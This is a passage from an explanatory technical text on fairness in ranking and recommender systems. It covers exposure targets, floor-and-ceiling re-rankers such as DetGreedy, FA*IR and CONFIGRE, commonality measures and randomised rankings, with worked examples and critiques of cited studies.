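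This example is extreme, and the loss can be much smaller. In simulations with two groups of about 30 candidates, where the model had much less information about one group, the new rule kept 86% of the advantage that sorting by score had over a random order. Its unfairness, added up over all ranks, was 1.1, compared with 15.4 for sorting by score and 9.2 for exposure in proportion to relevance. When the model had nearly equal information about both groups, the rule kept almost all of that advantage. The reviews also produce new data about the group on which the model has the least information, which should improve later scores.

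The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate for each group and that reviewers can recognise a qualified person. It suits a shortlist that staff read carefully, but is less suited to a video feed, where viewers don't examine each item and may scroll past a good one.

Uncertainty can also raise a group's exposure. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studied whom a dating platform should contact through AI agents, using a survey of 2,499 users about their willingness to receive such contact. In its model, noisier scores for one group lead the platform to contact more of that group's members and to choose them less accurately, so more of the contact is unwanted. The two results differ because the models express uncertainty differently. A calibrated model with little information about a group gives its members middling scores, so few of them reach the top. Raw,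 noisy scores are more spread out, so some people reach the top by luck. An auditor therefore has to know which kind of score a platform uses before predicting which group will gain exposure.

### Copying past behaviour

A target based on past interactions is easy to compute from a platform's logs:

target share = the group's past clicks or sales ÷ all past clicks or sales

It also seems democratic, because it gives people more of what they chose. But people can choose only from what a platform showed them. The small publisher has 2% of past sales, and we can't tell from the logs whether shoppers disliked its books or never saw them.

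Suppose all three publishers' books were equally appealing. If the small publisher gets 2% of exposure, it makes 2% of the next round of sales, which sets its next target at 2%. The imbalance continues indefinitely, whatever caused it, and a new publisher with no sales never gets any exposure. With the unequal scores in the bookshop example, the small publisher's share of sales falls to about 1% after one round and to 0.5% after two.

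*Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that recommenders create loops like this in practice. Studies of music found that recommendations reinforced already popular artists and moved male artists towards the top. Another study found that people whose recommended streams included more music by women also played more music by women when choosing for themselves. This is consistent with past choices partly reflecting past exposure, though it doesn't prove that recommendations shape taste.

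A defender of this target could divide each publisher's sales by the number of times its books appeared. That corrects for unequal exposure, but it turns the target into a relevance target, with the problems of biased and uncertain scores. It also works poorly for publishers whose books have hardly appeared, because a few sales are weak evidence of the books' appeal. A platform would have to show those books more often to get better evidence.

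### The worst-off provider, and providers with different needs

Another approach looks at individual providers and makes the lowest outcome among them as high as possible:

choose the ranking that maximises the smallest outcome received by any provider

This idea is called max-min fairness, and PMMF, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, is named after it. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Without other limits, max-min fairness gives each of the three publishers a third of exposure. It differs from strict equality when a publisher can't fill an equal share. If the small publisher had only enough titles to fill 20% of the places, max-min fairness would give it that 20% and the others 40% each, while strict equality would hold everyone to 20% and leave places empty.

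The share each group gets depends heavily on how the outcome is defined. If it is sales, the small publisher gets 53% of exposure because its books sell worst, so shoppers mostly see books they don't want. If it is exposure, each of the small publisher's ten titles in the pool gets seven times as much as each of the large publisher's 70. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) warns that matching a single overall target in this way overlooks unequal group sizes and uneven exposure within groups. One response is to guarantee every provider a modest minimum and allocate the rest by relevance, which protects the worst-off without letting them determine the whole list.

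Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, object that all exposure targets treat providers as if they wanted the same thing. A new brand may mainly want people to see its products, while an established one cares about sales. Their framework lets each provider put one value on a view and another on a sale:

gain = sum over items of [chance that the user looks at the item × (value of a view + relevance × value of a sale)]

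Each provider also has an expected gain. The ranking is fair when gain ÷ expected gain is the same for every provider.

In the bookshop, suppose the large and medium publishers value a view at 10 and a sale at 100, and the small one values a view at 30 and a sale at 50. One unit of exposure is worth 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 50 to the large publisher, 60 to the medium one and 40 to the small one. If their expected gains are in the ratio 5:3:2, exposure has to be in the ratio 5/50 : 3/60 : 2/40, or 50%, 25% and 25%. Tu and colleagues show that relevance targets are a special case, in which all providers value only views and each provider's expected gain equals its average relevance.

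They tested a ranking algorithm built on this idea with data from Amazon, Google Local and RateBeer. They measured the correlation between how strongly each provider preferred sales to views and the mix of the two it received. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.85 for the best version of their method, and between −0.12 and 0.32 for older methods adapted to the same goal. However, they had no data on what real providers wanted, so they drew the values and expected gains at random. The experiment shows that an algorithm can meet stated needs, but not that providers would state them honestly.

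A powerful provider could also dominate by influencing the expected gains. Tu and colleagues leave these to negotiation between the platform and providers, and suggest that they could protect disadvantaged providers or give more to merchants who pay higher promotional fees. If the large publisher paid to double its expected gain, its share would rise from 50% to 67% and the others would fall to 17% each, yet the ranking would still count as perfectly fair. A platform could guard against this by publishing the expected gains and barring payment for them, but the mathematics doesn't require either.

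### Commonality: reaching everyone in the audience

A group can get its full share of exposure while most people see nothing from it. For example, a film service could reach a target for West African films by recommending them only to people who already watch them. Ferraro and colleagues propose commonality, a measure of whether a whole population becomes familiar with a category.

Human editors first choose the categories, such as films by women or films from West Africa. For each user, the measure then computes recall, the fraction of the category that appears in the first k places:

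recall(k) = category items in the top k ÷ all items in the category

People stop at different points in a list, so Ferraro and colleagues use a browsing model with a patience parameter γ between 0 and 1. A higher γ means that people read further:

chance of stopping at rank k = (1 − γ) × γ^(k − 1)

familiarity = sum over ranks k of [chance of stopping at k × recall(k)]

In a long list, this works out as the average, over the items in the category, of the chance that the user gets as far as each item. Commonality multiplies the results for all users:

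commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

In this example, a category has two films, there are three users, and γ = 0.8. System A puts the two films at ranks 3 and 5 for all three users. System B puts them at ranks 1 and 2 for two users and at ranks 20 and 21 for the third.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average familiarity | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
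| System A | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.145 |
| System B | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.013 | 0.604 | 0.011 |

System B has the higher average, but its commonality is about 14 times lower because it barely serves user 3. If user 3 never got either film, commonality would be zero, however well the system served the other two. An average lets good service for some people make up for neglect of others, which a product largely prevents.

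On a real platform, the product becomes extremely small. With 1,000 users at 0.525 each, it is about 10⁻²⁸⁰, so Ferraro and colleagues use its logarithm, which ranks systems in the same order. Large categories also get low scores because of their size. With γ = 0.8, a category of 1,000 films can't give any user a familiarity above 0.005, even if it fills the whole list. The 2023 paper therefore combines categories by ranking the systems within each one and adding up each system's ranks. The system with the lowest total is best, but the total doesn't show how far apart the systems' scores were.

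Ferraro and colleagues base the justification on three principles of public service media such as the BBC and its Canadian and Australian counterparts: reaching everyone, offering diverse content and treating people as citizens as well as consumers. They connect these principles to cultural citizenship, the idea that belonging to a society includes a right to visible and dignified representation in its culture. They also cite the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's argument that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. If Hall is right, recommending a minority's films only to that minority is not enough, even if its filmmakers get all the exposure they deserve.

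An earlier paper, *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), tested the measure on films. Recommenders with higher NDCG tended to have lower commonality, with a rank correlation of −0.45. The 2023 paper covered films from MovieLens, music from Last.fm and books from LibraryThing, and combined categories differently. Its correlations between commonality and NDCG were −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music, so the film study alone does not show that commonality and accuracy generally conflict. Two existing measures of diversity and novelty correlated strongly with commonality in all three areas, at 0.70 to 0.85. Disparate exposure, a fairness measure, correlated about as strongly for films and books but only at 0.33 for music.

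Familiarity here means only that items appeared where a user would probably look. Neither study asked people whether they had become familiar with anything. The measure also assumes that everyone starts with the same background and sees one list. Ferraro and colleagues acknowledge that they have no later outcome to check the measure against, so the case for it has to rest on its principles. If a person has no interest in a category, the measure counts that as a failure to serve that person. This follows from the aim of shared experience, but someone who values personal choice will find it paternalistic.

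The editors hold most of the power in this scheme, since the formula would work just as well if they chose government propaganda as a category. Ferraro and colleagues want editors to answer to "value communities", groups of people who know and care about a kind of culture and whose judgements change through argument. They prefer this approach to choosing under-represented categories by statistics alone, which could promote content that does nothing for cultural diversity. In their experiments they chose the categories themselves, so the results show how the measure behaves but not whether such editors would choose well. They explicitly assume a democratic media environment and concede that even public broadcasters' independence from the state can be fragile.

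## Re-ranking one list with minimum and maximum counts

The most direct way to apply a target share is to limit how many places each group can take in a list. A floor is the smallest number of places a group may have, and a ceiling is the largest. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* sets both at every rank. For a group with target share p, the limits for the top k places are:

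floor = p × k, rounded down

ceiling = p × k, rounded up

A group with a target of 30% must therefore have at least one of the top four places, two of the top seven and three of the top ten. It can have at most one of the top three and two of the top six.

A single limit for the whole list would be simpler, but a platform could meet it by changing only the last rows. FA*IR (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports that a search for copywriters on XING, a job site that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries, returned 10% women in the top ten and 27% in the top 40, so recruiters who stopped early saw a much smaller share of women. Checking every rank is the strictest option. In their later survey, Zehlike and colleagues call it more practical to set limits at specific cut-offs, and the end of each screen would be a natural choice.

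### Filling the list one place at a time

LinkedIn's simplest algorithm, DetGreedy, builds the list from the top. At each rank it goes through these steps:

1. Work out every group's floor and ceiling for that rank.
2. If any groups are about to miss their floors, take the highest-scoring remaining item from those groups.
3. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining item from any group that is still below its ceiling.

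The paper gives an example with three groups, whose targets are 55%, 30% and 15%. Their floors and ceilings at some of the ranks are:

| Rank | Group 1 (55%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 7 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 10 | 5 to 6 | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| 11 | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 14 | 7 to 8 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |

Suppose the top nine places hold five items from group 1, three from group 2 and one from group 3. At rank 10, every group already meets its minimum, and group 2 has reached its maximum. DetGreedy therefore compares the next items from groups 1 and 3 and takes the one with the higher score. DetCons, a more conservative variant, takes the item from group 1 regardless of score, because group 1 must have a sixth item by rank 11, while group 3 doesn't need a second until rank 14.

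Looking ahead like this matters when two floors rise at the same rank. At rank 7, the floor rises from one to two for group 2 and from zero to one for group 3, but the list gains only one place. The ceiling on group 1 prevents a conflict because it allows that group at most four of the top six places, so groups 2 and 3 must already have at least two of the three places they need by rank 7. The paper proves that DetGreedy and DetCons never miss a floor when there are three groups or fewer.

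With four groups, DetGreedy can fail to meet the minimum counts. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two small groups have the best items. Every group's minimum is zero at ranks 1 and 2, so DetGreedy fills those ranks with an item from each small group. At rank 3 the minimum for both large groups rises to one, but there is room for only one of them. DetCons would have started with the large groups.

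LinkedIn's engineers tested the algorithms on a million simulated ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten. DetGreedy missed more minimum counts as the number of groups grew. DetCons missed none, although the engineers couldn't prove that it never would. They did prove that a more complicated algorithm, DetConstSort, never misses one. When a group's minimum count rises, DetConstSort inserts that group's best remaining item and moves it up past lower-scoring items, as long as none of them drops too far to satisfy its own group's minimum.

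DetGreedy had the highest NDCG of all the re-rankers in these simulations. LinkedIn chose it to balance recruiters' search results by gender, and adopted it worldwide after a live test. LinkedIn's data had few enough gender values for the three-group guarantee to apply. A company balancing every combination of three genders and three age bands would have nine groups and be safer with one of the other algorithms. LinkedIn also ran the re-ranker twice, once after each of its two scoring models, so that the shortlist passed to the second model was already balanced.

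### Allowing for chance, and for items in several groups

FA*IR, the algorithm in the 2017 paper by Zehlike and colleagues, protects a single group and sets only minimum counts, which it derives from a statistical test. The test compares the list with one filled by coin tosses, where each toss picks the protected group with probability p. A list fails if, at any rank, the probability that the tosses would have produced as few protected items or fewer is at most α, which the paper sets at 0.1. With p = 0.5, the group needs at least one of the top four places, two of the top seven and three of the top nine. Taking half of the places and rounding down would require two, three and four.

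The test therefore tolerates shortfalls that could have arisen by chance. However, FA*IR promotes a protected item only when the list would otherwise fail, so a group with consistently lower scores will get only the minimum the test allows in every list. Coin tosses would not produce that pattern. The six applicants from the first section, sorted by score with all three men on top, pass unchanged because the first woman is at rank 4.

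FA*IR tests every rank, and a fair list is more likely to fail by chance the more tests it has to pass. The algorithm therefore makes each test more lenient. For a list of 40 with p = 0.5, it lowers α from 0.1 to 0.0313, and the first protected item isn't required until rank 5. *FairSearch* (2019) packages the algorithm as a tool for search results. LinkedIn's engineers preferred plain proportions, partly because these are easier to explain than a significance test.

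FA*IR calculates its minimum counts. In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) instead let the user set any minimum and maximum counts, then look for the most useful list that satisfies them. They prove that this can be done efficiently when each item belongs to one group. If there are only maximums, a fast greedy algorithm finds the best list. With two groups, a maximum for one sets a minimum for the other, so this result also covers the six applicants.

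Items with several attributes are much harder to handle. Suppose a platform sets separate limits for language, genre and channel size, so that a Kyrgyz cartoon from a small channel counts towards three of them. Celis and colleagues prove that once items can have three attributes, even checking whether a valid list exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They offer a fast approximation for ceilings that works when there are plenty of items to choose from. In the worst case it can let a group have twice its ceiling, and it guarantees only a fifth of the best list's value when items have three attributes. They expect it to do better on real data. A platform with a few important attributes could avoid the problem by treating each combination as a separate group, but it would then have more and smaller groups.

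### Equal places, unequal exposure

Applying DetGreedy to the six applicants, with a target of 50% for each group, shows what counting places can and can't do. At rank 1 both floors are zero, so the highest scorer, A1, goes first. At rank 2 the floor for group B rises to one, which brings in B1. The same thing happens with each later pair:

| Rank | Item | Relevance score | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
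| 1 | A1 | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 2 | B1 | 0.77 | 0.631 |
| 3 | A2 | 0.79 | 0.500 |
| 4 | B2 | 0.76 | 0.431 |
| 5 | A3 | 0.78 | 0.387 |
| 6 | B3 | 0.75 | 0.356 |

The discounted score falls from 2.581 to 2.577, or 0.16%, and no other list within these limits would lose less. Group B's exposure rises from 1.17 to 1.42, while group A gets 1.89. Counting from the top of the list to any even rank, the women in group B hold half the places, but they get 25% less exposure than group A, compared with 45% less when the list was sorted by score.

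The remaining gap arises because a man comes first in every pair, and rank 1 alone carries 30% of the list's exposure. With A1 on top, the best order for group B within the limits is A B B A B A, which still gives the women 15% less exposure than the men. Putting a woman first would reverse the inequality. The platform could even it out by alternating which group comes first from one list to the next, but DetGreedy treats each list separately and puts A1 first every time.

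Small groups lose the most from this. If a group gets a place in a list of ten only when its minimum count rises, a target of 30% puts it at ranks 4, 7 and 10 and gives it 23% of the exposure. A target of 10% puts it only at rank 10 and gives it 6%. With a target of 5%, the group may not appear at all, because its minimum count stays at zero until rank 20.

Limits can apply to position weights instead of places. Mehrotra and Vishnoi extend their guarantees for uncertain labels to limits of that kind.

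### CONFIGRE: continents and countries together

*Characterization and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias in Recommender Systems* (Gómez Yepes, 2024), a doctoral thesis, collects a series of re-rankers that divide list positions by geography. The earliest use two groups, the leading country and everyone else, and later ones use continents and then countries.

The continent version, which Gómez and colleagues published in 2022, starts with a list of 20 items for each user and a pool of 150. It replaces an item from an over-represented continent with one from an under-represented continent, choosing the swap across all users that loses the least predicted relevance. It repeats this until every continent has its target share of places, then swaps items within the lists until exposure also matches the target.

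On the MovieLens films, with targets based on past ratings, this re-ranking almost eliminated the disparities between continents. NDCG fell only from 0.1395 to 0.1381 for BPR, the most accurate of the recommenders tested. With targets based on each continent's share of the catalogue, which were further from what users had rated, NDCG fell to 0.1334. The 2022 paper set targets only for continents because its authors expected targets for individual countries to cause a severe drop in quality.

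Two years later, Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups in Recommender Systems*, set targets for countries anyway. Their algorithm is called CONFIGRE, for coarse and fine-grained re-ranking. It works as follows:

1. **Set the targets.** Each continent's target is its share of the ratings in the training data, and so is each country's.
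2. **Fill the buckets.** The recommender supplies its 1,000 best items for each user. CONFIGRE sorts them into a bucket for each continent and a bucket for each country, with the most relevant items first.
3. **Choose ten items for each user**, in three phases:
   - Phase 1 goes through the countries from the least to the most represented, and adds items as long as a country is within its target.
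   - Phase 2 fills any gaps by letting countries exceed their targets, provided that their continent stays within its own.
   - Phase 3 fills whatever gaps are left with the most relevant items from anywhere.

If the pools contain too few Portuguese songs, for example, phase 2 can give the unused places to songs from elsewhere in Europe. For small countries, the algorithm has to count places across many users' lists. Because the targets match shares of past ratings, the United States, which has 57% of the ratings in the song data, would keep 57% of the places.

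Gómez and colleagues tested CONFIGRE with four standard recommenders on songs from 54 countries and films from 62. (One passage in the paper swaps these two totals.) BPR and SVD learn hidden traits of users and items, while UserKNN finds similar users and ItemKNN finds similar items. "Disparity" in the table is the sum of the absolute values of disparate visibility over all groups. Half of this sum is roughly the share of places that would have to move between groups.

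| Data | Recommender | Country disparity | Continent disparity | Countries shown | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | BPR | 57.5% → 6.2% | 45.3% → 0.4% | 2 → 16 | 0.0148 → 0.0117 |
| Songs | SVD | 37.5% → 3.2% | 11.9% → 0.2% | 3 → 26 | 0.0128 → 0.0110 |
| Songs | UserKNN | 13.2% → 0.5% | 10.8% → 0.0% | 48 → 53 | 0.0036 → 0.0037 |
| Songs | ItemKNN | 10.2% → 0.0% | 8.1% → 0.0% | 54 → 54 | 0.0036 → 0.0037 |
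| Films | BPR | 47.4% → 16.6% | 15.0% → 11.7% | 5 → 44 | 0.1131 → 0.1508 |
| Films | SVD | 63.9% → 18.9% | 15.1% → 9.8% | 4 → 42 | 0.1872 → 0.1795 |
| Films | UserKNN | 41.9% → 15.0% | 14.1% → 9.1% | 14 → 43 | 0.0563 → 0.0531 |
| Films | ItemKNN | 36.9% → 5.3% | 15.0% → 3.5% | 35 → 61 | 0.0791 → 0.0792 |

CONFIGRE reduced disparity in every case, and by much more than the 2022 re-ranker did on the same data. With BPR on songs, that re-ranker left the country disparity at 56.8% even when it had targets for countries. CONFIGRE still left a disparity of 15% to 19% on films with three of the four recommenders. The 2024 paper reports how many places each country got but not where in the lists those places were, so there may still be a gap like the one that remained between the six applicants.

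The paper describes the loss of quality as small. That is fair for most of its results, but NDCG on songs fell by 21% with BPR and 14% with SVD. NDCG on films rose by a third with BPR. Re-ordering could not have improved those lists if BPR's scores had been accurate, so BPR must have predicted poorly what people would watch.

The test also favours CONFIGRE. Gómez and colleagues split the ratings at random into training and test data, so both have almost the same mix of countries. A method that reproduces the mix in the training data therefore has an advantage in predicting the test data. The advantage would be smaller on a real platform, where tastes and catalogues change.

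### Matching items to the people who want them

CONFIGRE's targets don't account for which users see a group's items. *Enhancing recommender systems with provider fairness through preference distribution awareness* (Gómez, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a successor called DAP-fair. Its buckets pair the user's continent with the item's continent, so one bucket holds North American items recommended to European users. The target for each pair is its share of past ratings. The algorithm starts with the least represented pairs and relaxes its conditions in phases, much like CONFIGRE.

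One of the two datasets, from an online course platform, shows why the pairs matter. South American courses received 4.2% of all ratings, and 86% of those came from South American learners. Gómez and colleagues suggest that people favour courses in languages they know. Yet a version of BPR recommended almost no South American courses to anyone. After re-ranking with DAP-fair, recommendations of South American courses to South American learners were within 0.02 percentage points of the 3.6% target.

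DAP-fair also has a setting called loss tolerance, which limits how much less relevant a promoted item can be. With a tolerance of 25%, an item can enter the list only if its score is at least 75% of the score of the item originally in tenth place. With a tolerance of 100%, any item in the pool is eligible. This is how the setting affected NDCG on the course data:

| Recommender | Original | 25% tolerance | 100% tolerance |
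|---|---|---|---|
| BPRMF | 0.0350 | 0.0362 | 0.0373 |
| SVDpp | 0.0848 | 0.0722 | 0.0706 |
| UserKNN | 0.1924 | 0.1870 | 0.1667 |
| ItemKNN | 0.2046 | 0.1979 | 0.1890 |

The paper calls these losses negligible, which is hard to accept for SVDpp (17% at full tolerance) or UserKNN (13%). On the other dataset, which covers books, no recommender lost more than 4%. A low tolerance protects quality but moves fewer places. For UserKNN on courses, the disparity, summed from the published figures, was 4.8% before re-ranking, 4.2% with a tolerance of 25% and 2.5% with a tolerance of 100%.

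On books, a disparity of about 6% remained however high the tolerance, apparently because every user gets ten recommendations no matter how many books they have rated. In the tables of Gómez and colleagues, European readers gave 7.1% of the ratings but receive about 10% of all places. Their total is therefore 2.9 points above target with all four recommenders, both before and after re-ranking. Gómez and colleagues instead attribute the disparity to pools that ran out of suitable items, and expect pools of more than 1,000 to help, but a larger pool can't change the Europeans' total. Calculating the targets separately for each continent's users would fix this, because people who rate many books would no longer count for more.

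### Signs of failure

A list can look balanced at the top even when one group has too few items to fill its share. On the child's home page from the first section, ten of the 20 places are meant for local-language videos, but the pool has only four. DetGreedy will typically put them at ranks 2, 4, 6 and 8. An auditor who checks the top eight will find half in the local language, but the share for the whole page is 20%. FA*IR has the same weakness. If protected items run out, the top of the list still passes the test, but the rest may not.

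LinkedIn's engineers suggest that the algorithm should then fall back on the next-best group. That keeps the page full but hides the shortage, so the software should record every minimum it misses. An algorithm like CONFIGRE should instead record how many places it fills in phases 2 and 3. With BPR on songs, CONFIGRE showed music from only 16 of the 54 countries. It had more than 300,000 places to fill, enough to give about 30 to a country with 0.01% of the ratings, so the missing countries' songs were probably not in the pools.

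Weak filler items are harder to notice because the counts still meet their targets. A floor brings in the group's best remaining item however low its score is, and an average such as NDCG can hide a few very poor choices among many good ones. Engineers can compare the score of each item that a floor brought in with the score of the item it displaced. They should also check how people respond to the promoted items, since a low score may only mean that the system has little data about the group. If the items really are poor, a minimum score or a loss tolerance will leave the floor unmet rather than fill it with them, so the platform can see that the group has a shortage of good items.

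Small groups can lose out when they are counted as one large group, as with the split into American and non-American films. Gómez and colleagues also tested CPFair, a re-ranker that handles only two groups, by dividing the songs into North American ones and all the rest. With ItemKNN, the disparity between continents fell from 8.1% to 5.7%, but the number of countries in the recommendations fell from 54 to 9, and the disparity between countries rose from 10.2% to 23.4%. A target for "non-English" videos could likewise leave out Kyrgyz videos if Russian ones filled all the places.

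## Setting exposure by optimisation and randomised lists

Alternating the six applicants by gender still left the women with 25% less exposure than the men, and no fixed order can make the two groups equal. Rank 1 carries so much exposure that the group holding it gets 1.74 units even if its other two members come last, which leaves 1.56 for the other group. To equalise their average exposure, a platform has to show different lists at different times. Researchers call this randomised ranking, and Singh and Joachims worked out how to find the most useful randomised ranking that meets a given exposure constraint.

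### A table of probabilities

Singh and Joachims represent a randomised ranking as a table P, in which P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears at rank j. This table is sufficient because exposure and usefulness depend only on how often each item appears at each rank. For 20 items, it contains 400 numbers. Giving a probability to every possible order would require 720 numbers for six items and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20.

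Let u(i) be the relevance of item i and v(j) the weight of rank j. The problem is then to choose the table that maximises the expected discounted score:

sum over all i and j of u(i) × P(i, j) × v(j)

subject to these conditions:

- Each item's probabilities add up to 1 across the ranks.
- Each rank's probabilities add up to 1 across the items.
- No probability is below 0 or above 1.
- The table meets the exposure constraint: sum over all i and j of f(i) × P(i, j) × g(j) = h

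The values of f, g and h determine the fairness target. For exposure targets, g(j) is the position weight v(j) and h is zero. To give groups A and B equal average exposure, set:

f(i) = 1 ÷ (number of items in A) if i is in A, or −1 ÷ (number of items in B) if i is in B

The constraint then says that the average exposure of A minus the average exposure of B is zero. For exposure in proportion to relevance, divide by relevance instead:

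f(i) = 1 ÷ (total relevance of A) if i is in A, or −1 ÷ (total relevance of B) if i is in B

The problem does not multiply unknowns together, so it is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. Extra groups only add constraints. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) still uses this kind of table, which describes fixed and random lists equally well.

Some exposure targets are impossible to meet. Among the six applicants, group A can get at most 1.82 times as much exposure as group B, by taking the top three places. If A's average relevance were three times B's, no ranking could make exposure proportional to relevance, and the software would report that there is no solution. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items from neither group, which widens the range of possible ratios. Another option is to require a minimum exposure for group B instead of an exact ratio, and in this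 case sorting by score would already meet that minimum.

### Turning the table into lists

The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that any table meeting the row and column conditions is a weighted average of actual orders. To find them, the platform picks an order that uses only cells above zero and gives it a probability equal to the smallest value in the cells it uses. It subtracts that amount from each of those cells and repeats until every cell is zero. Each round sets at least one more cell to zero, so the process ends. N items never need more than (N − 1)² + 1 orders, or 362 for 20 items. The platform then draws one of these orders for each request, according to their probabilities.

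For the six applicants and equal exposure, the best table is:

| Item | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

It splits into two lists, each shown half the time:

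| List | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3 | 1.89 | 1.42 | 2.577 |
| B1 A1 B2 A2 B3 A3 | 1.42 | 1.89 | 2.563 |
| Average | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.570 |

Sorting by score gives 2.581, so equal exposure costs 0.43%. Shuffling all six applicants at random would equalise exposure too, but would cost 0.78%.

### Why no other policy does better

Suppose we lower every group A applicant's score by λ and raise every group B applicant's score by λ. Each unit of exposure then adds λ less to a policy's total if it goes to A and λ more if it goes to B. If the groups have equal exposure, these changes cancel out, so the policy's adjusted total is the same as its real one. No policy can have a higher adjusted total than sorting by the adjusted scores.

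When λ is 0.015, the adjusted scores are 0.785 for A1 and B1, 0.775 for A2 and B2, and 0.765 for A3 and B3. Sorting by these scores gives a total of 2.570, however ties are broken. No policy with equal exposure can exceed that total, and choosing between the two lists by coin toss achieves it.

In optimisation theory λ is called the constraint's multiplier, and it measures how fast the discounted score rises as the constraint is loosened. Here, allowing A's exposure to exceed B's by 0.1 would raise the discounted score by 0.0015. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, λ would be 0.385, about 26 times higher.

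The same argument applies to exposure in proportion to relevance. The best policy shows the list starting with A1 in 57% of cases and the other list in 43%, with a loss of 0.40%.

Rankings of real data may need less randomness. Singh and Joachims also ranked 25 news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance kept the second source out of the top four. When the sources had to receive equal exposure, the second source's first article appeared at rank 1 or 2, and the order was almost fixed after the first few places. Requiring exposure in proportion to relevance changed the ranking little, because sorting by relevance already nearly met that requirement.

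### What the guarantee depends on

Errors in the relevance scores distort the groups' shares of exposure when the target depends on relevance, but not when the target is equal exposure. Under either target, errors can also lead to a policy that isn't the most useful one and to a wrong estimate of how much usefulness is lost.

The choice of position weights matters more in some cases than in others. In the six-applicant solution, each group holds every rank half the time, so exposure is equal whatever the weights are. The weights do matter in an example with three videos, two in the dominant language with scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and one in the local language with a score of 0.50. Under logarithmic weights, the best policy that gives each language the same average exposure per video puts the local video first 21.5% of the time and second otherwise, which gives it a third of the total exposure.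 But if the first video plays automatically and the viewer ignores the rest, the local video gets only 21.5% of the exposure under the same policy.

Attention can also depend on what else is in the list. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) consider items that stand out from their neighbours, such as a paper with far more citations than the others on the page. Such an item draws more attention than its rank predicts, so the true exposure in that list is unknown. One table can often be split into lists in several ways, so they choose a split that mostly avoids lists with standout items. They found no loss of fairness or usefulness in their tests.

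The six applicants' table can also be split into A1 B1 B2 A2 B3 A3 and B1 A1 A2 B2 A3 B3. The averages don't change, but in each list the group with less exposure is 15% behind instead of 25%. The two lists are also closer in quality, at 0.28% and 0.59% below the sorted list, compared with 0.16% and 0.71% for the first pair.

Random draws take time to average out. After 100 draws, there is still a 6% chance that one of the two lists has appeared at least 60 times, leaving one group with at least 5.5% less exposure than the other. Kletti, Renders and Loiseau (2022), in *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings*, point out that ten coin tosses give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. They propose a fixed schedule that keeps each list's share as close as possible to its probability, which for two equally likely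 lists means alternating them. In their experiments, scheduling reached the target exposure faster than random draws did.

### Objections to random lists

When lists are randomised, two recruiters who type the same search may see different people at the top, which can look arbitrary. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, distinguish fairness before the draw from fairness after it. A coin toss between two equally good applicants for one job gives them equal chances, but one still ends up with nothing. If they compete many times, each wins about as often as the other. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) therefore recommends randomisation for searches that many people run, such as headhunters looking for the same kind of professional. Repetition also lets an auditor check that the draws were random, which is very hard with a single decision.

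Singh, Kempe and Joachims reply that fixed rules can be just as arbitrary. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is easy to defend but close to random. They propose that a candidate with, say, a 60% chance of being better than another should rank higher at least 60% of the time.

This can make recommendations much worse. Suppose a job portal has to recommend one person. It knows a majority-group candidate with a merit of 1. It also knows that one of ten minority candidates is slightly better and the other nine have a merit of 0, but not which one is better. The rule requires the portal to recommend each minority candidate a tenth of the time, so the average merit of its recommendations falls to about 0.1. The paper presents this as an incentive for the portal to learn more about the minority group. Until it does, nine out of ten employers get a useless recommendation.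 Rastogi and Joachims justify their own rule by comparing it with a lottery, but acknowledge that philosophers disagree about when lotteries are appropriate.

A single draw can also break a limit that holds on average. Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, put the typical deviation in a group's count at about √k for the top k places. That is about three places in a top ten, which could be unacceptable if the law requires every list to be balanced. Their algorithm draws only from lists that meet the group limits, while still giving each item its required chance of appearing near the top. For two groups with equal representation, they prove that it keeps at least 81% of the best possible usefulness. In their tests it lost at most 6% compared with earlier methods. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) describes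 another method that draws only from such lists, and it needs only an order of preference within each group, not scores.

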